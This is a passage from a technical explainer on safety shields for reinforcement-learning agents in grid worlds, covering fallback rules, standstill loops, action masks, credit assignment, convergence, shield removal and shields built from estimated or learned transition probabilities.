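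The backup controller can also define which actions are safe. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield allows an action if their backup policy could keep the risk within the limit afterwards. The backup policy only has to be good enough from the starting states, but a better one lets the shield allow more actions. The builder cannot simply swap in another fallback, such as an unchecked random move, because it may fail the same check as the agent's proposed action. The backup policy's action continues the plan that justified the previous step.

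Experiments don't clearly show which replacement is best. Krasowski and colleagues compared random replacement with two other ways of enforcing safety, masking and moving to the nearest safe action. Random replacement earned the highest reward on average over five learning algorithms, but the task was stabilising a simulated quadrotor. They also cite a study of energy systems in which a backup controller outperformed random replacement. Both results are weak evidence about grids, where the agent has only a few discrete moves and they lead to quite different places.

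### The standstill trap

Always replacing a blocked action with "stay" can stop the agent permanently, even though it looks like the most cautious choice. Suppose the agent's policy is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same action in the same state. If the agent proposes "east" and the shield substitutes "stay", the state does not change, so the agent proposes "east" again and the cycle repeats forever.

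Even standing still is risky on the slippery floor. The action "stay" has a risk of 0.02, of which about 0.01 comes from the step itself and the rest from later steps. An agent that stands there for 100 steps has about a 63% chance of slipping into the lava.

Some randomness in the policy eventually breaks the loop. If the agent picks one of its five actions at random on 10% of steps, it proposes "north" once every 50 steps on average. Even then, its policy may lead it straight back into the loop.

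The highest-value rule can also trap the agent if it learned its values without the obstacle. Suppose there was no lava during training, the goal earned a reward of 1, and γ was 0.95. "East" then has a value of 0.95, because the goal is two steps away. "Stay" delays arrival by one step and has a value of 0.90, while "north" delays it by two and has a value of 0.86. When lava appears and the shield blocks "east", "stay" has the highest remaining value. But that value is based on the agent going east on the next step, which the shield will never permit.

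Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured a similar effect with a simulated robot that steers around obstacles. They removed the distance readings from a trained policy, so that it drove blindly towards the target. Without a shield, the robot reached the target in 22% of runs and crashed in 78%. A shield against collisions ended the crashes but raised the success rate only to 40%, because in many runs the robot moved back and forth until time ran out.

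They then added a rule against repeating an action in the same place within a certain number of steps. This raised the success rate to 47%, and choosing the safe action closest to the proposed one raised it to 69%. About 1% of these runs ended in collisions, which they attribute to gaps between the robot's distance sensors. For fully trained policies, the improvement was much smaller, from 87% to between 90% and 92%.

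### When staying put is unsafe

When a hazard moves, "stay" can be safe at one step and dangerous at the next. Suppose an agent is in column 3 of a corridor and a pursuer is in column 5. The agent moves first, then the pursuer, each by at most one column. Column 1 is a refuge that the pursuer cannot enter.

The agent proposes "east", but the shield blocks the move because the pursuer could catch the agent in column 4. The shield substitutes "stay", which is still safe. The pursuer advances to column 4, and the agent could now escape by going west twice. But if the agent proposes "east" again and the shield substitutes "stay" again, the pursuer steps into column 3 and catches the agent.

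The full backward computation correctly allows "stay" and "west" at the first step and only "west" at the second. The accident happens because a hard-wired fallback bypasses the computed set. A post-shield should therefore check its fallback in each state like any other action, or its builder should prove beforehand that the fallback is always safe.

### Simulating what happens after the replacement

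A better replacement rule would take into account how the shield will act on later steps. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, do this for an agent trained with Dyna-Q, a form of Q-learning that also stores a model of the environment and learns from simulated moves. Their shield works as follows:

1. Check whether the agent's preferred actions stay safe for the next few steps, up to a horizon N. If so, execute the first one.
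2. Otherwise, make a temporary copy of the agent's values for all nearby states.
3. Simulate many moves from states within N steps. If a simulated move is unsafe, replace it as the shield would. Update the copied values with the results.
4. Take the action with the highest value in the copy, or occasionally a random one. Check it once more, execute it, discard the copy and start again.

In the lava example, simulating "east" would lower its value, because the shield replaces it with "stay" and the agent gets no closer to the goal. The value of "stay" would also fall, until "north" had the highest value.

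Step 4 executes only actions that pass the check, which proves that an agent that starts in a safe state remains safe, however poor the simulation is. Finding the best path also requires obstacles that do not move, a complete model, enough simulated moves, and a horizon that covers every state the agent can reach.

Jin and colleagues tested the method in grids of 6×6 and 7×7 cells. The agent could move in four directions or stop. It earned 50 for reaching the goal, lost 50 for a collision and lost 1 per step. After training, they changed the grid. In one test, new obstacles blocked the learned path. In the other, a gate that had always been open stayed closed until the third step. The table gives the number of steps the agent took divided by the smallest possible number, averaged over several starting cells:

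| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | collided | collided |
| no shield, retrained in the changed grid | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| shield with a fixed "stop" | never arrived | 1.00 |
| predictive shield, N = 0 | never arrived | 1.07 |
| predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Always replacing a blocked action with "stop" failed completely in the first grid but worked perfectly in the second, where waiting at the gate happened to be the best plan. Jin and colleagues note that walking around would have been faster if the gate had stayed closed until step 7 or later.

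With N = 0, the simulation corrects the values only in the agent's own cell. When the agent steps aside, its old values lead it back, and the shield allows this move because it is safe. Simulating one step further was enough to break this loop. The occasional random moves help the agent escape any remaining loops, but they also made its paths about 5% too long. In the first grid, each step took 1.76 seconds to compute with N = 2, compared with 1.15 seconds with N = 1.

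The shield writes the simulated results to a temporary copy of the agent's values. If it wrote them into the permanent values, the agent would keep avoiding the gate after it had opened.

The experiment used only two hand-made grids and one competing replacement rule, and it does not show whether simulation beats a ranked list or a random safe action. The method is also poorly suited to moving obstacles. An obstacle that moves one cell at a time could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid, so a shield that must allow for all of them would leave the agent few moves.

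### When no action is safe

All these rules assume that a safe action exists. An agent that starts in the winning region of a correct model always has one, but the set of allowed actions can be empty in other cases:

- The agent starts outside the winning region.
- The shield has an action limit, and an unlikely outcome of an allowed action takes the agent somewhere too dangerous to meet it.
- Several shields or rules each allow some actions, but no action satisfies them all.
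- The environment does something that the model rules out.

When no action is within the risk limit, Pranger and Könighofer's software, Tempestpy, allows the actions with the lowest risk. On the ice from the earlier example, with an action limit of 0.05, the pre-shield allows only "north", which has a risk of 0.1. This is above the limit but is the lowest risk possible from that cell. A post-shield that always substitutes "stay" would not guarantee this minimum, because staying on the ice for one step has a risk of 0.19, the same as going east and almost twice the risk of going north.

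If an accident is certain whatever the agent does, every action has a risk of 1 and the rule allows them all, including a step into the lava. A builder could break the tie in favour of the action that delays the accident longest, in case the model overestimates the risk.

Robots have more options when an action is blocked. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes trying four responses in order: brake, reverse to the last position that offered a safe action, search among more candidate actions, and call a human operator. Searching again makes sense for a robot that has sampled only some of its possible movements, but not in a grid where the shield has already checked all five moves. The paper also recommends reporting how often the robot needs these responses alongside its collision rate, since a robot could avoid collisions by constantly stopping and still do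 nothing useful.

The other option is to lower the requirement, which Könighofer and colleagues (2025) call the practical solution when no safe action exists. The builder can raise the action limit or weaken a rule. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) automate such changes in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. Their software detects when the environment breaks an assumption in the specification, then repairs the specification while the agent is running, using a program that learns logical rules. It weakens the agent's goals only when necessary and as little as possible. After any such change, the guarantee covers only the weaker requirement, so the builder should decide in advance which rules may be weakened.

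### Checking in advance that a safe action always exists

A builder can often ensure before the agent starts that the set of safe actions will never be empty, by checking that the specification is realizable, meaning that the agent can satisfy it whatever the environment does. Realizability is stronger than satisfiability, which requires only that some run obeys the rules. For example, "never get caught" is satisfiable if the pursuer might wander off, but it is realizable only if the agent can escape every possible pursuit.

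Kim and colleagues call a shield "proper" if it can supply a safe action in every situation. For a finite grid, the backward computation already tests for this, because the specification is realizable if the agent starts in the winning region.

The check matters most when a builder combines rules. Suppose the agent stands on a cell with lava on all four sides. It can avoid the lava forever by staying there, but a rule against repeating an action in the same cell would forbid the second "stay" and leave no action that satisfies both rules.

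Kim and colleagues found that testing can miss such conflicts. They varied how many past moves their repetition rule took into account and how many categories it sorted actions into. With a memory of 100 moves and 3 categories, the shield ran out of safe actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With 30 categories this never happened in testing, but the formal check proved that it could, because 100 moves are enough to forbid all 30 categories in one place. A conflict that occurs in one episode out of a thousand has a 61% chance of never appearing in 500 episodes.

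A shield with an action limit needs an extra computation to ensure that the agent always has an action within the limit. The builder can treat every state in which no action meets the limit as unsafe, then run the worst-case backward computation to keep the agent out of these states. This makes the shield less permissive. For example, it would block the move along the sloped dry cell beside the ice, although the risk of that move is only 0.004.

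A shield needs a fallback even when its specification is realizable, because the environment may depart from the model. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues then allows every action. A builder who expects the model to be wrong occasionally should instead use a rule such as choosing the least risky action, with risk computed from a model that includes the unexpected event.

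## Training an agent with a shield

A shield keeps an agent safe whether or not the agent learns anything from it. But if the learning algorithm doesn't account for the shield, the agent can learn slowly, or learn a policy that works only while the shield is on.

### Action masks for a pre-shield

A pre-shield gives the learning algorithm an action mask, a list with one "true" or "false" per action. In the lava grid, the cell at column 2, row 2 has lava to the east, so its mask for north, east, south and west is "true, false, true, true".

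A Q-learning agent uses the mask whenever it chooses an action. If it is exploring, it picks at random among the allowed actions, and otherwise it takes the allowed action with the highest estimate. It also needs the mask for the update after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated return for action a in state s, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the estimate. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the maximum should cover only the actions a′ that the shield allows in s′. Suppose every step gives a reward of −0.01 and all estimates start at 0. Until the agent finds the goal, the estimates for the moves it tries fall below 0, but the estimate for the blocked move into the lava stays at 0 because the agent never tries it. A maximum over all actions would select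 that 0, and the agent would overestimate the return from the cells beside the lava.

If the agent's policy is a neural network, the mask is the hard filter described earlier, which removes the blocked actions and rescales the probabilities of the remaining actions. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives a theoretical justification for training policy-gradient agents this way.

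### Which action gets the credit

A post-shield may replace the action the agent chose with a different one, so the builder has to decide which of the two to credit with the result. A mask avoids this choice because the agent always executes the action it chose.

Suppose all estimates in column 2, row 2 are 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.95. The agent proposes "east", and the shield executes "north" instead. The step earns no reward, and the best estimate in the new cell is 0.90, because the goal is three steps away. The update therefore moves an estimate halfway from 0 towards 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. The result depends on what the algorithm updates:

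| Credited action | Estimate for "east" | Estimate for "north" |
|---|---|---|
| blocked action | 0.43 | 0 |
| blocked action, with a penalty of 1 | −0.07 | 0 |
| executed action | 0 | 0.43 |
| both | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| both, with a penalty of 1 for the blocked one | −0.07 | 0.43 |

In the first row, the agent now rates "east", a step into the lava, as its best move. This does no harm in this cell while the shield is on, because proposing "east" takes the agent north. But the agent has learned nothing about "north", the move it made. It will keep proposing "east", so the shield has to intervene on every visit, and the agent will walk into the lava if someone removes the shield.

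Crediting the executed action gives "north" the correct value but leaves "east" at 0, so the agent does not learn that "east" is bad. The last row records both facts.

The penalty for blocked proposals can be small. If the shield always replaces "east" with "north", proposing "east" has a long-run value of 0.86 minus the penalty, while proposing "north" has a value of 0.86. Any positive penalty therefore makes the agent prefer "north" eventually. The penalty does not change which route is best, because the agent can avoid it by proposing the safe action itself. However, an agent that keeps exploring at random will still incur penalties occasionally near the lava, and some algorithms include these in their estimates. With those algorithms, a large penalty can drive the agent away from a good route beside the lava.

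#### Advice that depends on the algorithm

Könighofer and colleagues (2025) recommend tying the reward to the executed action. This suits Q-learning, which is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions its policy would not have chosen. On-policy algorithms, such as the widely used policy-gradient method proximal policy optimisation (PPO), assume that their data come from the current policy. That assumption is false if a shield replaces some actions and the algorithm trains on the replacements as if its policy had chosen them.

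Krasowski and colleagues compared the options on their simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. Penalizing the blocked action gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Crediting the executed action lowered the reward when the shield chose replacements at random, most clearly with PPO. They recommend the penalty where possible, and crediting executed actions only in off-policy learning. For PPO in a grid, a mask avoids having to choose which action to credit.

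#### How a penalty can spread to other cells

If an agent stores its estimates in a table, a penalty in one cell affects only that cell, but a neural network shares parameters across cells, so the penalty can also make the agent avoid the same action where it is useful. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a corridor that leads to a staircase. The action "descend" is useless in the corridor, so training makes it less likely there. The same updates also make it less likely at the staircase, before the agent has ever reached it.

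With n actions, the probability of "descend" at the staircase is provably at most e^(−K)/n, where K grows with every update as long as the network represents the staircase and the corridor similarly. For five actions and K = 5, this bound is about 0.13%, compared with an initial probability of 20%. A mask prevents this drop because it leaves blocked actions out of the update. With a shield, the effect should be small for ordinary moves, which are safe in most cells. It matters more for an action that the shield blocks almost everywhere, such as opening a door that is safe to open from only one cell.

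### Why learning still converges

In a finite MDP, Q-learning's estimates converge to the true optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Alshiekh and colleagues show that such convergence guarantees still hold with a shield, because a fixed shield and its environment together form another MDP.

With a pre-shield, the new MDP is the old one without the blocked actions. With a post-shield, let ρ(b | s, a) be the probability that the shield executes b when the agent proposes a in state s. If a is allowed, the shield executes a itself. The probability of the next state is then

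P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ ρ(b | s, a) · P(s′ | s, b),

where the sum covers all actions b. This probability depends only on the current state and the proposed action, which is exactly what an MDP requires. From the agent's point of view, "east" is simply an action that leads north. An algorithm that converges in every MDP must converge in this one.

A shielded agent converges to the best policy that the shield permits. If the shield blocks the shortest safe route because its model overestimates the danger, the agent learns the best route that the shield still allows.

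The argument has several conditions:

- **The shield must not change.** If the builder adjusts the risk limit during training, ρ changes and there is no single MDP to learn. The same happens if the shield substitutes the action with the highest current estimate and the algorithm credits the blocked one. If Q-learning credits the executed action instead, and takes its maximum over allowed actions, the shield acts like a mask and the argument holds again.
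- **The agent must see everything the shield's decision depends on.** Under the bomb rule, whether the shield allows "stay" depends on the count as well as the cell. If the agent sees only its cell, the same action in the same state has different results depending on the past. The agent's state must therefore include the count. For a rule such as "never enter lava", the cell is enough.
- **The algorithm must have a guarantee to begin with.** Q-learning's proof applies to a table of estimates. Agents with neural networks generally have no such proof, with or without a shield.

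The first condition is stricter than necessary. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that Q-learning also converges with a shield that changes over time, given an additional assumption about the shield. Their proof compares the changing shield with a fixed one and treats every difference between them as an error. Convergence can therefore be compatible with a shield that improves and then settles, but a shield that the builder keeps tightening and loosening never settles into a fixed one.

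### The first grid experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested post-shields on two grids with a tabular Q-learning agent. On both grids, the agent had to visit coloured regions in a given order, with a reward for finishing and a penalty for breaking a safety rule. The 9×9 grid contained walls and four bombs, and the agent had to avoid crashes and follow a rule about the bombs. In the 15×9 grid, the agent had to avoid the walls and an opponent that circled the centre. The shield for the 9×9 grid took 2 seconds to compute.

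Only the unshielded agents ever had negative rewards, and the shielded agents tended to learn faster. In the 9×9 grid, the unshielded agent with ordinary penalties eventually did as well as the shielded one, so the shield's benefits there were safety and faster learning.

Part of the speed came from the extra updates mentioned earlier. When the shield blocked a proposal, an agent that listed one action updated two estimates, and an agent that listed three could update four. The experiment therefore does not show how much blocking alone speeds up learning.

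In the 15×9 grid, the agents penalized for blocked actions did not find the best path. This is the opposite of what Krasowski and colleagues found with the quadrotor. Alshiekh and colleagues do not explain the result or state how many runs their curves are based on, so the result is weak evidence against penalties.

### From a grid to a shielded agent in three steps

Until recently, anyone who wanted to repeat such an experiment had to write a formal model of the grid and connect the shield to the learning software by hand. Pranger and Könighofer automated both steps. Their library Tempestpy computes shields and attaches them to environments that use Gymnasium, the standard Python interface for reinforcement learning. MiniGridSafe, their extension of the popular grid-world library MiniGrid, adds slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat, and other moving figures. A user gives each figure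 a list of tasks, such as walking to a cell, moving at random or following the agent.

Getting from such a grid to a shielded agent takes three steps:

1. **Generate the model.** The function `write_prism()` translates the grid into PRISM, a modelling language that several model checkers can read. The result is an MDP if the agent is alone and a game if there are other figures. The user doesn't have to read it, but can do so to check, for example, what happens on a slippery tile.
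2. **Compute the shield.** A `ShieldFactory` takes the model and a safety query like those shown earlier, and computes the risks once, before training. The user then sets the risk limit.
3. **Attach the shield.** A `PreShieldWrapper` around the environment supplies an action mask at every step, and the user trains an agent with any algorithm that accepts masks.

For other algorithms, Tempestpy has a `PostShieldWrapper`, which replaces actions instead. Pranger and Könighofer warn that its corrections may bias what the agent learns. Outside MiniGridSafe, the user has to write the PRISM model and the translation function mentioned earlier.

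### Recent results with masks

Three recent experiments used pre-shields and PPO. In each, the results are averages over five runs.

Könighofer and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to fly a drone through a grid and deliver packages without hitting buildings or a second drone. In the shield's model, the second drone was trying to cause a collision. The agent received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for each violation and a small penalty for every step. The shielded agent never collided and learned to deliver efficiently in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward.

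Pranger and Könighofer's adversary experiment had a similar design, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 per step. The adversary patrolled a fixed route, and the shield had a risk limit of 0. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it well. Its reward stayed low, and the number of times it was caught rose steadily until training ended.

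On the slippery cliff, the unshielded agent kept falling into the lava, while the shielded agents earned a high reward early in training with a risk limit of either 0.01 or 0.001. The shielded agents still fell in a few times, which is consistent with the guarantee because the limit applies to each action, not to the whole run.

In all three experiments, the shielded agent had an advantage beyond the blocking itself, because its shield contained an accurate model of the hazards that the unshielded agent had to discover. The results show how useful such a model can be, but not that a shield uses it better than another method would, such as route planning.

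### Why shields speed up learning, and when they slow it down

A shield can speed up learning by preventing accidents that would end episodes early, as in Carr and colleagues' maze of traps. Suppose the way to the goal runs past lava for ten steps, and at each step one of the four moves leads into it. An agent that moves at random survives all ten steps with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so it rarely gets far enough to find the goal. With a shield, every episode can continue. The agent also has fewer actions to try and doesn't have to learn to avoid the hazard. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) think not having to learn this explains the drone result, because avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the task.

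Shields do not always have this effect. Alshiekh and colleagues found that a shield in the video game *Seaquest* prevented violations but left the learning curve unchanged. According to the 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues, enforcing safety can improve performance when the safety rule and the task reward similar behaviour.

A shield can also slow learning or lower the final reward:

- A very strict shield may block the best route, as the risk limit of 0 did in the wind experiment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that in the extreme case it can prevent exploration altogether.
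- A post-shield with a backup controller narrows exploration, as described earlier.
- Unsafe states can be informative. An agent that has slid into lava a few times knows how ice behaves, and may use that knowledge elsewhere.

A shield can reduce the number of steps an agent needs to learn and still make training take longer. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained PPO agents to fly a simulated drone in a figure of eight. Their shield made the smallest correction that kept the drone within its limits, and they started every episode from a state the shield could keep safe. The shielded agents needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200 out of 250, but each step took about five times as long to compute, so reaching that return took roughly twice the computing time. A shield for a small grid avoids most of this extra computing time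 because it only looks up stored results.

Some reported gains also come from unequal comparisons. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning. In some of those studies, only the agents with a safety mechanism had easier starting positions or tuned settings. Once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for such differences, almost all the improvements disappeared. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that safe starting states alone made learning significantly faster, so a fair comparison has to give both agents the same starting states.

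### Removing the shield after training

A builder may want to remove the shield after training, perhaps because the final device is too slow to run it. But an agent that has never encountered a hazard may not have learned to avoid it. With a mask, the estimate for stepping into the lava never changes from its starting value. A neural network may do worse, because if "east" is a good move in all the surrounding cells, the network is likely to rate it highly beside the lava too, having never been trained on the result of that move there.

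Hamilton and colleagues studied agents' dependence on a safety mechanism used during training. They trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds, and tested them with the mechanism on and off. They concluded that training with such a mechanism always carries a risk of dependence.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how far a penalty for corrections reduces it. The penalty grew with the size of the correction and with a weight that they varied. They trained five agents for each weight and tested them from 100 starting states:

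| Weight of the penalty | Return with the shield | Return without the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the agents relied so heavily on corrections that they could hardly fly without them. With a penalty weight of 10, they flew equally well with or without corrections, with almost no loss of return. Without the shield, however, the agents still broke the limits at every weight, though less often at higher weights. The task gave them an incentive to do so, because the permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure of eight the drone was supposed to follow.

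Another option is to train the agent to predict the mask. Zabounidis and colleagues added a second output to the policy network to predict which actions are valid, and trained it alongside the masked policy. In tests on grid-based games, ordinary masked agents failed when the masks were removed, while agents using their own predicted masks scored 43.2, compared with 43.9 using the true masks. However, a single wrong prediction beside the lava can be fatal, and the average score may barely reflect it.

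When Carr and colleagues removed the shield gradually, as described earlier, the agent also committed far fewer violations than when they removed it at once, but it still committed some. Penalties, predicted masks and gradual removal can all make an agent less dependent on its shield, but none of them preserves the shield's guarantee, which comes from checking every action before the agent carries it out. If the final device is too slow to compute a shield, a builder can often compute the allowed actions for each state in advance and store them, which takes 400 bits for a 10×10 grid with four moves.

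## Building a shield when the environment's behaviour is not known

Building a probabilistic shield requires knowing how likely each action is to cause an accident. If the builder does not know how slippery the ice is, the direct way to estimate it is to let an agent walk on the ice and count the slips. When the ice is next to lava, this method causes the accidents the shield is meant to prevent.

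### How many tries an estimate takes

Suppose an agent tries an action n times and slips k times. The estimated slip probability is k/n. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this estimate is likely to be from the truth. To be within a distance e of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2e²).

About 26,500 tries, from ln(200)/0.0002, are enough to estimate the slip probability to within 0.01 at 99% confidence. If the true probability is 0.1 and every slip ends in the lava, the agent will fall in about 2,650 times during those tries. Halving the error quadruples the number of tries, while raising the confidence to 99.9% increases it only to about 38,000.

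Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for every probability, so it requires more data than necessary when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come from the exact distribution of the number of slips, are narrower there. At a slip probability near 0.1, about 6,000 tries give the same precision. About 530 tries without a slip are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that the probability is below 0.01.

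A shield needs such an estimate for every action in every cell, and all of them have to be right at once. A 15×15 grid with five actions has 1,125 pairs of cell and action. If each pair has one unknown slip probability, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of about 61,600 tries per pair, or 69 million in total.

If the builder knows that all icy cells behave alike, a single estimate is enough for all of them, and the agent can practise on ice far from any lava. This removes the danger, but the shield's guarantee then depends on the ice beside the lava being no more slippery than the ice elsewhere.

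### Safety under the worst probabilities that fit the data

A shield that treats an estimated probability as the true one can easily be wrong. Suppose the true slip probability is 0.1, the action limit is 0.05, and the agent has stepped on the ice 20 times. The chance that it slipped at most once is about 39%. If so, the estimate is at most 0.05, and the shield allows a step with twice the permitted risk.

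The robust shield that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published in 2026 uses a set of possible probabilities instead of a single estimate. A robust MDP is an MDP in which each action has such a set, and an imaginary opponent picks the actual probabilities from it. The risk of an action becomes

worst risk(s, a) = max Σ P(s′) · x(s′),

where the maximum covers every distribution P in the set for action a in state s. As before, x(s′) is 1 if s′ is unsafe and otherwise the lowest risk of any action there. If a move has only two outcomes, the opponent simply picks the highest slip probability in the set. With more outcomes, it shifts as much probability as it can to the most dangerous ones.

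The 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the ice show the effect:

| Tries | Slips | Point estimate | Interval | Allowed with ε = 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.049 to 0.176 | no |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.082 to 0.120 | yes |

To enforce a run limit, the shield uses the declared budgets described earlier, where the agent commits to a risk budget for each possible next state. The average of these budgets must now stay within the current budget for every distribution in the set. Suppose the run limit is 0.15 and the agent is about to leave the ice. After 1,000 tries, the shield treats the move as having a risk of 0.120, which leaves the agent a budget of about 0.034 for the rest of the run. If the slip probability were known to be 0.1, the agent would keep about 0.056.

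Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is sound, meaning that every policy it accepts meets the run limit under all the probabilities in the sets. They also prove that it is optimal, meaning that for every policy that meets the limit under all those probabilities, the shield accepts one with the same expected return. If the program only approximates the risks from above, the accepted policy's return may be slightly lower.

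"Optimal" refers to the sets, not to the real environment. A policy that always makes one trip onto the ice has a true risk of 0.1, but its worst-case risk after 100 tries is 0.176. With a run limit of 0.15, the shield rejects this policy although it is safe. As the amount of data grows, the sets shrink and this loss approaches zero.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) applies confidence intervals to the opposite problem, where the builder knows how the environment behaves but must estimate the sensors' error rates from labelled data.

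### What the confidence level covers

If each of m intervals is wrong with probability at most τ, all of them are right with probability at least 1 − mτ. For 95% overall confidence, the builder therefore sets τ to 0.05/m.

The number of intervals depends on whether the builder already knows which transitions are possible. If so, the 15×15 grid needs at most 5,625 intervals, because each action has at most five outcomes. Otherwise, any cell might follow any other, and the grid needs 225 × 5 × 225 = 253,125 intervals. By Hoeffding's inequality, the larger number of intervals increases the tries needed per action by only about 30%.

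Unknown transitions cause a more serious problem, because no amount of data can prove that an outcome the agent has never seen is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this by assuming a known minimum probability p_min for every transition that exists. Once the lower bounds of the intervals for the observed outcomes add up to more than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, so no other outcome can exist. If p_min is 0.025, an existing outcome has at most a 0.1% chance of not occurring in 273 tries. But if the agent slips into the lava once in a thousand moves, the assumption is false and the shield may not account for the danger at all.

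The confidence level and the run limit are separate probabilities. With 95% confidence and a run limit of 0.01, there is up to a 5% chance that the data were misleading, in which case the shield's guarantee does not hold. The probability of an accident in a run can therefore be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. To bring the total near 1%, a builder has to raise the confidence well above 99%, which takes few extra samples.

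### Experiments with samples from a simulator

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the robust shield on two versions each of a data-streaming task, a 15×15 grid with bombs and a small *Pac-Man*. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair and built the intervals at 95% confidence. For comparison, they gave the same type of shield either the true probabilities or point estimates from the samples.

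- With point estimates, agents often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety requirement when samples were few or moderate in number.
- With intervals, agents met the requirement wherever the shield could be built. Their rewards were low with few samples and approached those of the shield with true probabilities as the number grew.
- In a slippery version of *Pac-Man*, small samples left the intervals so wide that no policy met the requirement in the worst case, so there was no shield at all.

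The tests of safety were fairly easy. Four of the six tasks required only a 0.5 probability of a safe run, and each measurement covered 15 episodes. An agent that has an accident in 5% of episodes will complete 15 episodes without an accident almost half the time. The evidence that the shield is safe therefore comes mainly from the proof. The experiments are more informative about how point estimates fail and the drawbacks of small samples.

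All the samples came from a simulator that can start in any state and try any action, including a step towards a bomb. Taking 20,000 samples for each of the grid's 1,125 state-action pairs requires 22.5 million moves without a shield. These moves harm nobody in a simulator, but sampling on a real floor would be as dangerous as unshielded training, since the guarantee begins only after sampling ends.

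The simulator must also have the same probabilities as the real environment, or the intervals will describe the wrong environment. But it can leave out features that do not affect safety, such as the coins in *Pac-Man*, so the shield for that game needed samples for only 4,624 states.

### Estimating the probabilities during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* criticises methods that collect data first, because they leave the agent unprotected during collection. Its own method keeps the shield active while the agent gathers data. The builder has to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The software counts the agent's transitions, turns the counts into probability intervals and recomputes the shield from time to time.

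The paper compares robust and optimistic shields when an action's risk is known only as an interval. A robust shield compares the upper end of the interval with the risk limit, while an optimistic shield uses the lower end. If the risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic shield allows it.

Both approaches can fail. In the icy grid, an agent that starts on the dry floor has no data about the ice, so as far as the agent knows, the probability of slipping there could be almost anything. A robust shield therefore blocks the step onto the ice. The agent then never collects data about the ice, so the shield keeps blocking the step even if the true risk is tiny.

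An optimistic shield allows a step until the lower end of the confidence interval for its risk exceeds the limit. Suppose the slip probability is 0.3 and the limit is 0.15. After nine falls in 30 tries, the 95% interval runs from 0.147 to 0.494, so the shield still lets the agent try again and risk a tenth fall.

A worst-case shield needs only the list of possible transitions, not counts of how often each occurs. It can therefore protect the agent from the first step onward, and the agent can safely estimate every probability inside the winning region. But the builder mainly wants estimates for actions outside that region, such as the step onto the ice, and the shield never permits those actions.

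### Learned automaton models

Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, earlier tried to learn the shield's whole model during training, including which transitions exist. The builder supplies only the safety rule and a function that extracts the safety-relevant part of each observation. In their grids, that part was the floor type and the directions of any pits in neighbouring cells.

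The method alternates between training and building a shield:

1. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes. In the first round, the shield allows everything.
2. A program arranges all recorded runs in a tree, in which runs that begin alike share a branch. It then merges points in the tree if what follows them is statistically similar. The result is an MDP with far fewer states than the tree.
3. A model checker computes a new shield from this MDP, and the agent returns to step 1.

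The shield allows an action if its probability of staying safe over the next two steps is at least 95% of the highest available. When a risk-free action exists, this rule also allows actions with a risk of up to 5%, which the relative limit on risk described earlier does not.

The learned model has gaps wherever the agent has not tried an action. During training, Tappler and colleagues assume that an untried action leaves the agent as safe as it was, because otherwise the shield would prevent exploration. For the final shield, they propose assuming instead that every untried action violates the rule.

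They tested Q-learning agents on 24 slippery grids, made up of three layouts in eight sizes. Each run had 30 rounds, and they repeated every experiment 30 times. The results depended on the layout:

| Layout | Effect of the learned shield |
|---|---|
| Zigzag past pits | no difference in the three smallest grids; better average results in the larger ones |
| Slippery shortcuts | hardly any difference in any size |
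| Walls and pits | no difference in the three smallest grids; fewer falls and higher returns in the larger ones |

In the largest grid with walls, the shielded agents reliably reached the goal after about 18,000 episodes, while the unshielded agents had not done so after 30,000. The shield helped most where the learned model was much smaller than the grid, so experience from one place applied to many others. In the slippery shortcuts, the pits were further from the best routes and the agents found safe paths by themselves.

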